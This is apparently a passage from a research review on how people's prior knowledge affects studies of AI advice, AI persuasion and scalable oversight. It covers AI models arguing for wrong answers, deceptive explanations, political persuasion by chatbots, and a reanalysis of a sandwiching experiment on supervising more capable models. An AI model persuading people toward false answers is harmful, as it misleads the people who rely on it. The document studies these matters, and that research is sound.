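Measuring beliefs only after the task can also give inaccurate results, because the task itself can change them. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) describes a project in which people wrote arguments for a given claim, whether or not they believed it. At first, the researchers asked people what they believed only after they had finished writing, but in later rounds they also asked beforehand, in case writing the argument had changed the belief. Asking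 people whether they changed their minds is also unreliable. Jordan and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with 965 students, in which many of those whose answers changed reported that their opinion had stayed the same.

### A design that isolates the effect of asking

The Solomon four-group design directly tests whether a pretest changes raters' later answers. Researchers randomly assign raters to four groups, which differ in whether they answer a question beforehand (the pretest) and whether they see the AI's advice (the treatment). All four groups answer at the end. Suppose these are the results:

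| Final accuracy | With advice | Without advice | Effect of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretest | 68% | 56% | 12 points |
| No pretest | 72% | 52% | 20 points |

The advice raised accuracy by 20 points among people who hadn't answered the question before seeing it and by 12 among those who had, so the pretest reduced its effect by 8 points. Without advice, people who answered twice scored 4 points higher than those who answered once, perhaps because they thought about the question for longer.

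A study with only the top left group would compare that group's first and final answers. If 52% of the first answers were right, accuracy would rise by 16 points. This matches neither effect in the table because it reflects both the 4 points from answering twice and the 8-point reduction.

The 8-point figure is an interaction, so detecting it takes a large sample. If each rater answers one question and accuracy has a standard deviation of 50 points, a study would need about 4,900 raters for an 80% chance of detecting it. Few studies of AI advice are that large, so most could miss interference of this size.

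### Evidence from large survey experiments

Political scientists have done the most to measure pretest effects. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) showed in six studies that asking the same people more than once tends to give the same results as asking them only after the treatment, but with much more precision. According to Jordan and colleagues, a study needs about 1,000 people without a pretest, or 200 to 600 with one, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

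Jordan and colleagues then repeated the comparison with 13,163 American adults from three survey panels. Everyone took part in six experiments. The researchers measured each person's opinion once in two of these, chosen at random, and twice in the other four. Estimated effects were smaller with repeated measurement in 16 of 18 comparisons.

In three of the experiments, the first measurement was a true pretest. Participants in one learned that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the federal budget. In the most representative panel, this raised support for foreign aid by 8.9 points on a 100-point scale without a pretest and by 6.5 points with one. All three experiments ran in all three panels, and the effect was smaller with a pretest in all nine cases, averaging 9 points instead of 12. Only three of the nine differences were statistically significant, but chance is unlikely to explain why all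 nine went in the same direction.

Jordan and colleagues still recommend repeated measurement for most survey experiments, because the gain in precision usually outweighs a small bias. But while a pretest makes a small study more accurate, it can make a very large one less accurate, because adding raters reduces noise but not bias. For example, if the true effect is 12 points, a pretest might reduce it to 9 while cutting the standard error from 5 points to 3. The typical error, which combines bias and noise, would then be 5 points without the pretest and √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2, with it. With nine times as many raters, it would be about 1.7 points without the pretest and 3.2 with it.

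The two studies' results probably conflict mainly because the first had too few participants to rule out a modest reduction. Neither study tested AI advice. Participants mostly gave opinions on policy, and other questions could come between the two measurements. In a typical study of AI advice, raters answer a factual question and immediately see the AI's answer, and their own first answer may appear next to it, as in Fu and Hanaki's study. Interference could be stronger in such studies, although Jordan and colleagues found repeated measurement suitable even in very short surveys.

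### Whether the person or the AI should answer first

Experiments that vary whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's answer are closer to the usual AI study. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI's assessment along with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first, and could revise it after seeing the AI's assessment.

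When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its assessment from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made a provisional judgment before seeing it (p = 0.07). Those who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional judgments, including about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much asking first reduced the AI's influence. The AI flagged about 11% of findings, or roughly 1,160 of the 10,560. The eight radiologists added 47 flagged findings that they hadn't reported at first, so the share of flagged findings they reported rose by about 4 points, from 61% to 65%. If the other group would also have reported 61% without help, the AI raised its share by about 10 points. With 19 radiologists, neither figure is precise, but a researcher who used only provisional diagnoses could have concluded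 that these experts almost ignored the AI.

Asking people to decide before they see an AI's advice helps researchers measure reliance, but it can also reduce reliance, which some designers of AI tools want. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing", meaning designs that make people think before they accept an AI's answer. He and colleagues describe three such designs, which asked people to decide first, showed advice only on request, or made people wait for it. People relied less on wrong advice with these designs than when the AI's recommendations were simply explained, although they tended to trust and like the designs less. The designs helped most among participants who enjoy effortful thinking.

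Findings are mixed on whether answering before seeing AI advice improves final decisions. Fogliato and colleagues cite a study by Green and Chen that found a marginal improvement and an earlier study of their own that found no difference. Fu and Hanaki cite a study by Yin and colleagues in which physicians did best when they received AI advice after making an initial diagnosis.

Differences in the AI's accuracy could explain some of this disagreement. On the findings experts were most likely to agree on, radiologists who answered first were 4 points more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and 2 points less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). At those rates, answering first would improve accuracy only if the AI was right less than two-thirds of the time, and the AI in this study was right 94% of the time overall. Standard errors of up to 4 points make the threshold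 very uncertain, but whether sticking to a first answer helps or hurts can depend on how accurate the AI is.

### Putting distance between the answer and the advice

Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 participants to judge either people's incomes from census profiles or their professions from online biographies. They wanted a baseline answer for every case, but worried that asking for it immediately before showing the AI's prediction would make people less inclined to follow the prediction. As a compromise, each participant first completed all 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases in a new order with the AI's predictions and explanations.

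Participants often failed to notice that cases were repeated, or couldn't immediately recall their earlier answers. That should weaken both commitment and anchoring. Some also formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's prediction, without being asked to in that part of the study. Asking such people for a first answer may do little to change their behaviour.

Everyone in this design worked alone first, which is a weakness because any improvement from practice would look like an effect of the AI. Five practice cases with feedback probably reduced this problem, but a group that did the 16 cases twice without AI would have shown how much people improve from practice alone.

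Researchers can instead have half of the participants start with the AI and half without it, then switch. Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* that averaging the two rounds gives the right answer only if the carryover, meaning the effect of the first round on the second, is the same in both orders. Suppose AI help raises accuracy by 10 points. People who start with the AI learn from it and score 6 points higher when later unaided, while those who start alone gain 2 points from practice. The second-round difference between people with and without AI is then 10 + 2 − 6 = 6 points, so averaging the two rounds gives 8 points instead of 10.

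Researchers often test for a difference in carryover and average the rounds if they find nothing significant. Liu and Zhang show that this is unsafe. Using real data from one of Clifford and colleagues' studies, they subtracted 0.2 points, on a three-point scale, from the second answers of people given one of the two orders. The difference in carryover was still not significant. They support using both rounds, but advise researchers to explain why carryover should be equal and to report how large a difference would overturn the result. The first round alone is still a valid experiment.

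### When to ask what people think of the AI

The same dilemma applies to questions about the adviser. For each of 30 news articles, Fu and Hanaki's participants estimated how much a human had written, received advice and answered again. In the original sessions, the researchers asked only after the task whether AI or humans would be more accurate at it. By then, participants had seen 30 pieces of advice, so their answers weren't strictly prior beliefs. In later sessions, the researchers asked the question before the task.

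Among people who received ChatGPT's advice, the share who expected AI to be better did not differ significantly between the 45 who answered afterwards, in 2023 and 2024, and the 42 who answered beforehand, in 2025. The introduction to the paper presents this as evidence that timing didn't matter. The later discussion is more cautious, because opinions of AI may have changed between the two periods, which could have hidden an effect of timing. The average weight participants gave ChatGPT's advice also fell from 0.59 to 0.51.

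For advice from other students, the share who trusted humans more did differ between the earlier and later sessions (p = 0.0091). But the sessions differed in year and source of advice as well as in when the question was asked, since later participants received answers from students in previous sessions. Randomly assigning people in the same session to answer the question before or after the task would isolate the effect of timing.

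### Choosing a measure for the purpose

A quiz is a good choice for blocking or statistical adjustment. If randomisation is sound and raters take the quiz first, mistakes in classifying them make the estimate less precise but don't bias the average effect. They do bias a comparison between informed and uninformed raters, so a study making that comparison needs a longer quiz with several options per question, preferably taken under supervision.

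Credentials and years of experience are suitable measures of knowledge when an institution will use them to make a decision, such as a hospital choosing which doctors should use an AI. Self-ratings are best kept for studies of confidence.

To count how many people the AI corrected and how many it misled, researchers need people's answers to the same questions before they see the AI's. To find out how far people will follow an AI that answers before they do, researchers should leave these first answers out of the main experiment and measure knowledge in a separate random group. A study that needs both can randomly choose some raters to answer first and compare their final answers with everyone else's. Unless the study is very large, finding no difference would be weak evidence that answering first didn't affect the final answers.

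## Whether persuasion results hold for people who know the subject

In large experiments, conversations with AI have changed people's minds about political issues, conspiracy theories and quiz questions. Researchers usually recruit participants from the general public, most of whom probably know little about the subject the AI discusses. Experts might be harder to persuade, but theory doesn't settle whether they are, and very few of the experiments tested it.

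### Why knowledge could work in either direction

Someone who knows a subject well can think of objections to a weak argument, but they are also more likely to be interested enough to follow the argument and able to understand it. In the 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire combined these effects by splitting persuasion into two steps, taking a message in and then accepting it. The chance of persuasion is the chance that a person takes the message in multiplied by the chance that they then accept it.

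| Knowledge | Takes the message in | Accepts it, having taken it in | Persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Medium | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% |

People with a medium amount of knowledge are the easiest to persuade here, because they follow the argument but can't find many faults in it. The political scientist John Zaller applied similar reasoning to public opinion in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), arguing that politically aware people encounter more political messages but are better at recognising and rejecting those that conflict with their existing views.

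Experiments change the first step, taking in the message. Participants agree to read the message or talk to the AI, so even those with no interest in the subject take in much of what it says. If everyone in the example took in the message 90% of the time, the AI would persuade 72% of people with low knowledge, 45% with medium knowledge and 9% with high knowledge. Knowledge would then seem only to protect people from persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, participants talked politics with an AI for nine minutes on average, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that they don't know how many people would do that outside a survey.

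An AI can also persuade people by helping them understand a subject. Jones and Bergen (2024) point out in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that very few people understand how the greenhouse effect works, so a language model could influence attitudes to climate change by clearing up misunderstandings. This wouldn't work on a climate scientist, who already understands the greenhouse effect.

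### Arguments people have already heard

Knowledgeable people may also keep the same opinion because the argument already persuaded them when they heard it before. Druckman and Leeper (2012), in *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments*, call this pretreatment and warn that it can lead researchers to underestimate a message's effect.

Suppose an argument for a new tax raises support by 10 points on a 100-point scale the first time someone hears it and has no effect after that. If 70% of participants have already heard it, an experiment would give these results.

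| Participants | Share | Support without the message | Support with the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never heard the argument | 30% | 50 | 60 | 10 points |
| Heard it before | 70% | 60 | 60 | 0 points |
| Everyone | 100% | 57 | 60 | 3 points |

The 3-point average correctly describes the effect of showing the argument to this population once more. It does not mean the argument is weak, since the argument has moved everyone who heard it by 10 points.

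Both groups were equally easy to persuade, but people who follow the news were more likely to have heard the argument, and they were persuaded before the study began. A researcher who compared the two groups could make the worse mistake of concluding from the table that informed people resist the argument. Their higher starting support suggests that they were persuaded earlier, though they might have favoured the tax for other reasons. Testing everyone with an argument nobody has heard would distinguish pretreatment from resistance more clearly.

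### Questions with a right answer

On a factual question, being informed means knowing the right answer, which researchers can test. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) uses such questions to compare persuasion toward right and wrong answers. The researchers gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-option questions, including trivia, illusions and forecasts, and paid them for right answers. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted about each question with a person or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

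| Quiz takers | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude | 82.4% right | 55.1% right |
| With a human persuader | 78.0% right | 62.4% right |

People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time. Claude raised accuracy by 12 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15 when it argued for a wrong one. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 gave similar results, with a gain of 8 points and a loss of 17.5.

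Liu and colleagues measured prior knowledge only by the average score of the people who worked alone. They didn't select people by what they believed or ask for an answer before the conversation. Correcting that average for guessing suggests that about 40 in 100 people knew the answer to a typical question, if good hunches count as knowledge. But the results don't show whether Claude misled people who knew the answer or people who didn't.

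| Situation | Right, of 40 who know | Right, of 60 who don't | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Claude misleads only people who don't know | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Claude misleads only people who know | 25 | 30 | 55 |

The first case is much more plausible than the second, but the truth could be a mixture of the two. Recording each person's answer and confidence before the chat would have narrowed the possibilities, but it might also have made people less willing to change their minds.

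One exploratory result suggests that knowledge can protect people even on questions they can't answer. Some quiz takers remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. They followed Claude 72.6% of the time before this happened and 60.5% afterwards. Human persuaders caught in the same way lost almost no influence (60.0% before and 59.1% after). Perhaps people who catch an AI in one falsehood trust it less on everything else.

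This distrust seems to have been partly selective. Claude's success at arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while its success at arguing for right ones fell by about 0.5, which was not statistically significant. However, the researchers measured confidence after each conversation, so the people who caught Claude arguing for a wrong answer may have differed from the rest in more than knowledge.

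### Conspiracy beliefs and false explanations

In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) selected 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it, then GPT-4 argued against it over three rounds. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, compared with people who chatted about a neutral topic, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

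Most of these theories are false, so selecting people who believed them left out nearly everyone who knew the right answer. The result is therefore much better evidence about people who are confident and wrong than about informed people. Participants described what they believed and why, but this didn't test how much they knew about the evidence.

Some people who believe a conspiracy theory know it in detail, such as the names of witnesses or the supposed flaws in an official report. Jones and Bergen note that Costello and colleagues partly credit the AI's success to its familiarity with little-known versions of these theories and with counterarguments that an ordinary person wouldn't know. This suggests that detailed knowledge of one side gives limited protection against persuasion by an AI that knows both. In later experiments, Costello and colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared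 when they told the AI not to use facts and evidence.

Danry and colleagues (2025) showed 589 people news headlines with AI-generated explanations of why each was true or false. Deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did, but logically invalid explanations were less convincing. Readers can use reasoning skill to notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, even if they know nothing about the story. A well-constructed false explanation is harder to catch that way, so knowing the facts should matter more there.

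Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested explanations of varying persuasiveness on questions that nobody could answer from memory. They asked 320 people to use a short list of personal details to predict whether a student had passed a course, or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o made a prediction and, for most participants, gave reasons for it. The reasons led people to follow the AI more often whether or not it was right, but didn't significantly change their accuracy.

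The researchers asked about education and tested participants' understanding of risk only after the task, and neither measures how much someone knows about schools or incomes. A teacher might have judged the explanations about students better than other people did, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

### Political opinions

Policy questions are different because two people can know all the relevant facts and still disagree. Supporting a particular tax doesn't show that someone is informed, and someone with a strong opinion about it may know very little. Researchers have to define knowledge of a policy in another way, such as knowing how the tax would work, recognising the main arguments on both sides, or doing well on a general test of political knowledge. These kinds of knowledge can affect persuasion differently, since someone who does well on the general test may never have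 heard the case for changing the planning rules.

The largest study of AI persuasion, by Hackenburg and colleagues, collected 76,977 responses from adults in the UK. The researchers assigned political issues at random from a list of 707 and had one of 19 AI models argue for a position. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, participants moved 9.4 points towards the AI's position compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Those who initially disagreed with the position moved 15.2 points.

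Disagreeing with a position doesn't show knowledge of the issue, and people who disagree can also shift further toward that position. The researchers recorded participants' political knowledge but used it to help the AI tailor its arguments, and this tailoring added less than half a point to the effect. Their main results don't break down the effect by participants' level of knowledge. The only screening test checked whether people could write adequately.

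The study offers indirect evidence that prior knowledge might matter, because the AIs persuaded mostly by supplying information. Models told to focus on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across different instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If only new claims persuade, someone who already knew 10 of the 20 claims in a conversation would move about 3 points less than someone who knew none.

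That calculation is speculative, since the study didn't record which claims were new to whom. A long list of facts may also impress people who already know some of them, and people who know the true facts can still be persuaded by invented ones. About 19% of the AIs' claims were mostly inaccurate, and the share was higher in some of the most persuasive conditions. Experts should spot more of these than laypeople, but few could check 20 claims in nine minutes.

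*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found a strong association between how much people learned from a conversation with an AI and how much their attitudes changed. Learning wasn't associated with what they did afterwards, even though some conversations raised the share who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. Someone who learns nothing new from an AI might therefore keep their opinion of a policy and still be persuaded to sign a petition. This is only a possibility, because how much someone learns during a conversation isn't a direct measure of how much they knew before it.

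### Familiar candidates and an unfamiliar ballot measure

Differences between elections are consistent with pretreatment. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AIs that argued for one of two leading candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland, or for one side of a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The table gives the gap, on a 100-point scale, between people who heard the case for one side and those who heard the case for the other.

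| Vote | Participants | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Harris or Trump, United States | 2,306 | 2.9 points |
| Carney or Poilievre, Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 points |
| Trzaskowski or Nawrocki, Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 points |
| Psychedelics measure, people without extreme views | 193 | 22.7 points |

American voters had heard about Donald Trump for years, while many people in Massachusetts had probably heard few arguments about psychedelics. Based on pretreatment, we would therefore expect a small gap for the presidential election and a large one for the ballot measure.

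Party loyalty could also explain much of this difference. The figure for psychedelics leaves out people with extreme views, whom the AI always tried to move toward the opposite side. Strong opponents became 14.8 points more supportive than a control group, and strong supporters became 5.6 points less supportive. These two figures compare hearing one side's arguments with hearing none, so they aren't directly comparable with the gaps in the table. People who started with firm views still moved, but they may not have known much about psychedelics.

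The AI's use of facts mattered in these experiments too. When the researchers told the AI to avoid facts and evidence, the gap between the two groups fell from 10.0 to about 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland.

Scientific American reports that people who were less informed about politics were the most persuadable. This is the most direct statement available on the question, but it needs some caution because, for Canada and Poland, the researchers included education, political interest and political involvement in their exploratory analysis of who was persuaded most, but no test of knowledge. The most important characteristic was trust in AI in Canada and age in Poland. People interested in politics usually know more about it, but they may also have heard more of the arguments or feel more loyal to a party.

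Other recent work has focused on the persuader. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven leading models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) examines expertise only in the human persuaders, so it leaves open whether an AI that argues better than an expert can also change an expert's mind.

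### Deciding in advance what people know

Researchers can control what participants know instead of measuring it. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which one player tries to persuade another to choose one of three policy proposals. Nine facts describe how the proposals would affect outcomes such as safety or public trust. The persuader knows all nine, but the other player (the target) starts with only five.

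The researchers arranged the missing facts so that a persuader could win by telling only part of the truth. In this simplified example, the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A, and the numbers measure how good each proposal looks to the target.

| Facts the target knows | A | B | C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| The original five and two good facts about A | 2 | 0 | 1 | A |
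| All nine | 2 | 3 | 0 | B |

Everything the persuader says is true, but the target chooses A when B would be better. A target who knew all nine facts and decided only by those facts and their own priorities would choose B whatever the persuader revealed.

In the first experiment, the target was a program that did that. OpenAI's o3 did very well as the persuader when it could see the program's information and preferences, but no better than chance when it had to discover them by asking. Human persuaders did moderately well in both cases. When people replaced the program as targets, o3 outperformed the human persuaders, including in a final experiment on targets' real beliefs. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people without working out what they know, by other means such as rhetoric.

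If rhetoric works on its own, giving people the missing facts may not fully protect them. The game doesn't test this, because every target starts with the same number of facts. A researcher could test it by randomly giving some targets all nine facts and seeing how often an AI could still talk them into choosing A.

A similar approach would work with real policies. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* shows part of the method.

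In this 2026 paper's experiments, researchers recorded people's beliefs, gave a randomly chosen group a general warning, and then had an AI try to change participants' minds. In one experiment, they also told a third group about the particular AI's motives. The warnings were about the persuader rather than the subject, but researchers could randomly assign lessons on a subject in the same way.

*Factual Knowledge Can Reduce Attitude Polarization* (2025) reports an experiment on gun control in which facts alone changed people's attitudes and reduced polarization. Lessons before an AI persuasion experiment could therefore change participants' attitudes before they see the AI's arguments, a problem known as pretreatment. To allow for this, researchers could measure attitudes again after the lessons and have the AI use arguments that the lessons hadn't covered.

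### How much protection knowledge gives

AI is very probably less persuasive on factual questions when people already know the answer. They have nothing to learn from a true argument and have a reason to reject a false one. In Yaniv's experiments on advice, better-informed students gave other people's estimates less weight. None of the AI persuasion experiments described here shows how much knowing the answer reduces persuasion, because none compared people who knew an answer with people who didn't.

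For political opinions, the evidence points the same way but is much weaker. AIs persuade largely by providing information, and they had a large effect on opinions about a ballot measure that few people had heard much about. Both findings suggest that people who already know the arguments would change their opinions less. But for some of them, this would be only because the arguments had already persuaded them, not because knowing the subject protects them from persuasion.

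Without these comparisons, the 9.4-point average in Hackenburg and colleagues' study is consistent with very different effects on people who know the subject. If a fifth of participants knew their issue well and didn't move at all, the others must have moved by nearly 12 points on average. If knowledge made no difference, both groups moved by 9.4. The average therefore can't be used to estimate how far civil servants or doctors would move, or to conclude that they wouldn't move at all.

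Researchers could narrow this range with data they already have. Hackenburg and colleagues report collecting responses from 42,357 people. Even counting each person only once, this sample would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.1 points in persuasive effect between the more and less knowledgeable halves. This assumes that scores had a standard deviation of 20 points and that the treatment and control groups were equal in size. Unequal groups would make the test less sensitive, but it could still detect a difference much smaller than the average effect. The comparison wouldn't prove that knowledge caused the difference, since knowledgeable people also differ in age, education and party loyalty.

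The gap in the evidence reflects what researchers have chosen to study. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, reviews experiments on AI persuasion published between January 2022 and October 2025. It does not include the audience's knowledge of the subject among the five main influences it identifies on how well AI persuasion works. Those five are the form of the interaction, the model's size and ability, the instructions the model receives, personalisation, and whether people know the text comes from an AI.

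## Whether gains in oversight experiments came from what raters knew

An oversight method can look effective because raters already knew many of the answers. The first experiment to use a design called sandwiching shows how hard it is to separate that knowledge from the method's effect.

### Supervising a model that experts can still check

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed sandwiching as practice for supervising AI systems that outperform people. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group then tries to get the model to do the task as well as the more capable group would.

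Cotra's main example was medical advice. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had been trained on a lot of text about illness, but by default it wrote what a random internet user might write. In a sandwiching experiment, people with no medical training would try to get sound advice from such a model, and doctors would then assess the result. Cotra agreed with a commenter that the experts should contribute nothing before that assessment, not even training data, because supervisors will have no one to ask once AI systems know more than every expert.

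Sandwiching depends on the less capable group lacking knowledge that the model has. If one of the supposed laypeople is a nurse, the good advice may come from what the nurse already knew. Researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who ask a model to plan software that they lack the expertise to check.

### The 2022 experiment

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, hired ten people through a data-labelling company and assigned five to each of two sets of questions. One set came from MMLU, a collection of four-option multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice exams for school pupils, undergraduates and professionals. One of its questions asked for the legal name of a clause that limited how a buyer could divide up farmland.

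The other set came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about stories that later debate experiments used with the text hidden. Here raters could see the story but had only five minutes for a task that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes of reading.

Each person answered 100 questions while chatting with an AI assistant from Anthropic, then a different 100 without it. They could ask the assistant anything and restart the conversation whenever they liked. The researchers used existing answer keys in place of experts.

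| Accuracy | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Raters alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Raters with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

For the "best prompting" row, the assistant reasoned through each question 20 times, and a second model picked the best attempt. On MMLU, the assistant also saw five solved examples. Raters who used the assistant still scored about 10 points higher on both sets than the assistant did with this prompting.

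The raters saw the right answer after each question, which real supervisors of an advanced AI could not do. This feedback could have taught them when to trust the assistant, but their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. Because they worked with the assistant first, any benefit from practice would have raised their unaided scores and made the assistant look less useful.

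On MMLU, the raters' average confidence rose from 54% without the assistant to 80% with it, and they went from slightly underrating their accuracy to slightly overrating it. Bowman and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and don't recommend plain conversation as a way to supervise more capable systems.

### Two raters who knew too much

The figures in the table cover only eight of the ten raters, because Bowman and colleagues removed two who had beaten the assistant's best score. One, in the MMLU group, scored 84% without help, and the other, in the QuALITY group, scored 89%.

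Their reason was that sandwiching requires raters who lack something the model can provide. They couldn't fully rule out cheating, but other contact with the two raters suggested that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the two scores, because a single rater's score on 100 questions has a standard error of only 3 to 5 points.

Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the removals create "a real but unavoidable selection effect", which makes it harder to notice cases where the assistant doesn't help. Simple arithmetic gives an idea of its size. The four remaining raters gained an average of 18.2 points on MMLU and 28.2 on QuALITY. If the fifth rater in each group had gained nothing, the averages would have been

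(4 × 18.2 + 0) / 5 ≈ 14.6 points on MMLU

(4 × 28.2 + 0) / 5 ≈ 22.6 points on QuALITY

The assistant could also have misled the two strongest raters. If both had dropped to 71%, roughly the lowest assisted score that Bowman and colleagues mention, the average gains would still have been large, at 12 and 19 points.

The removals had the opposite effect on the comparison with the AI, making the group's lead over the assistant smaller. With a fifth MMLU rater scoring 84%, the group's assisted accuracy would have been 77.1% instead of 75.4%. But the larger lead would have been even weaker evidence about oversight, because the additional accuracy would have come from someone who didn't need the assistant.

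Removing these two raters was reasonable for a study of people who lack the relevant knowledge. A screening test on separate questions would have been better, because Bowman and colleagues identified the outliers from the same baseline scores that they used to calculate the gain. The four remaining MMLU raters still had some relevant knowledge, since they answered 57% of questions correctly without help, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

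### Signs of answering or deferring

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations. On MMLU, raters sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly (p = 0.013). The difference was larger in a repeat of the experiment, at 3.6 messages against 5.8.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that raters may have answered questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the assistant. People who know an answer have little to ask, so their conversations will be short and their answers usually right. The abstract of the paper's conference version opens with this reanalysis.

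The length of the conversations is weak evidence by itself, because careful raters who checked everything would also talk longest about the hardest questions and get more of those wrong. Raters also clearly did more than defer, since copying the assistant's answer takes one message and even their correct answers took several messages. They told the researchers they split questions into true-or-false claims, restarted the conversation to see whether the assistant would contradict itself, and learned to distrust its arithmetic.

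A more useful test is whether all this work made them more accurate than answering or deferring would have. The first section's simple model predicts an accuracy of *k* + (1 − *k*)*a* for raters who know a share *k* of the answers and otherwise copy an AI with accuracy *a*. Correcting the MMLU raters' unaided score for guessing among four options gives

*k* = (0.572 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.43

The predicted accuracy with the assistant is then 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 75.6%.

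| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of answers known (*k*) | 43% | 31% |
| Assistant's accuracy (*a*) | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Predicted accuracy together | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| Actual accuracy together | 75.4% | 76.8% |

The prediction almost exactly matches the result on MMLU, but on QuALITY raters did about 5 points better than predicted. The calculation is only an illustration, though, and the close match on MMLU is partly luck.

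The prediction assumes that the assistant was as likely to be right on questions the raters couldn't answer as on those they could. If the assistant did better on the questions raters knew, the prediction is too high. For example, suppose it was right on 75% of the MMLU questions that raters knew. To average 57.2%, it must have been right on only 44% of the others, and the predicted accuracy falls to 68%. The actual result would then be 7 points higher than raters could reach by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the assistant on the rest.

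The prediction could also be too low, since Bowman and colleagues expected the assistant to know specialised facts that the raters didn't. The published averages don't help settle this, but the underlying data could, because the assistant also answered the questions that raters tried without help.

Using separate questions for the two conditions adds noise. The gap between prediction and result has a standard error of roughly 2.5 to 5 points, depending on how similar the four raters' answers were, so the 5-point surplus on QuALITY could be chance.

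The surplus also depends on the choice of *a*. If raters had got answers from the assistant as good as those from the best prompting, the model would predict 80% on MMLU and 77% on QuALITY, leaving no surplus on either. However, supervisors need to be able to get better answers out of an AI by questioning it well, so a gain from that skill would count in the method's favour.

### Why the stories may be different

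The QuALITY raters had to find their answers in a story, so *k* there mostly reflects what people could work out in five minutes. Their notes describe a way of checking that needs no prior knowledge. They asked the assistant for a quotation that answered the question, then searched the story for it. When the assistant paraphrased, they searched for distinctive words it had used.

Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on these questions. Raters sent an average of 4.5 messages whether they ended up right or wrong.

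Bowman and colleagues also combined the four raters' answers in a vote weighted by confidence, which raised assisted accuracy from 76.8% to 86.0% on QuALITY but only from 75.4% to 78.0% on MMLU. Raters who copy the same assistant tend to make the same mistakes, which a vote can't remove. The smaller improvement on MMLU therefore fits the idea that raters deferred more there, although each rater had a separate conversation and the assistant may have given them different answers.

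Voting also shows how much the MMLU raters knew between them. Without any AI, their combined answers were right 66.0% of the time, about as often as the assistant with the best prompting. From that baseline, the assistant added 12 points instead of 18. On QuALITY, the accuracy of the combined answers rose from 50% to 86% with the assistant.

Prior knowledge could explain most of the MMLU gain, but there is much less reason to think it explains the gain on QuALITY.

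### Questions on law, surgery and Lojban

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on subjects that few people know: contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on 75% of them.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions before and after chatting with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They weren't allowed to use the web. Half read the AI's arguments for both answers before the conversation. Everyone's instructions described the questioning techniques that Bowman and colleagues' raters had found useful.

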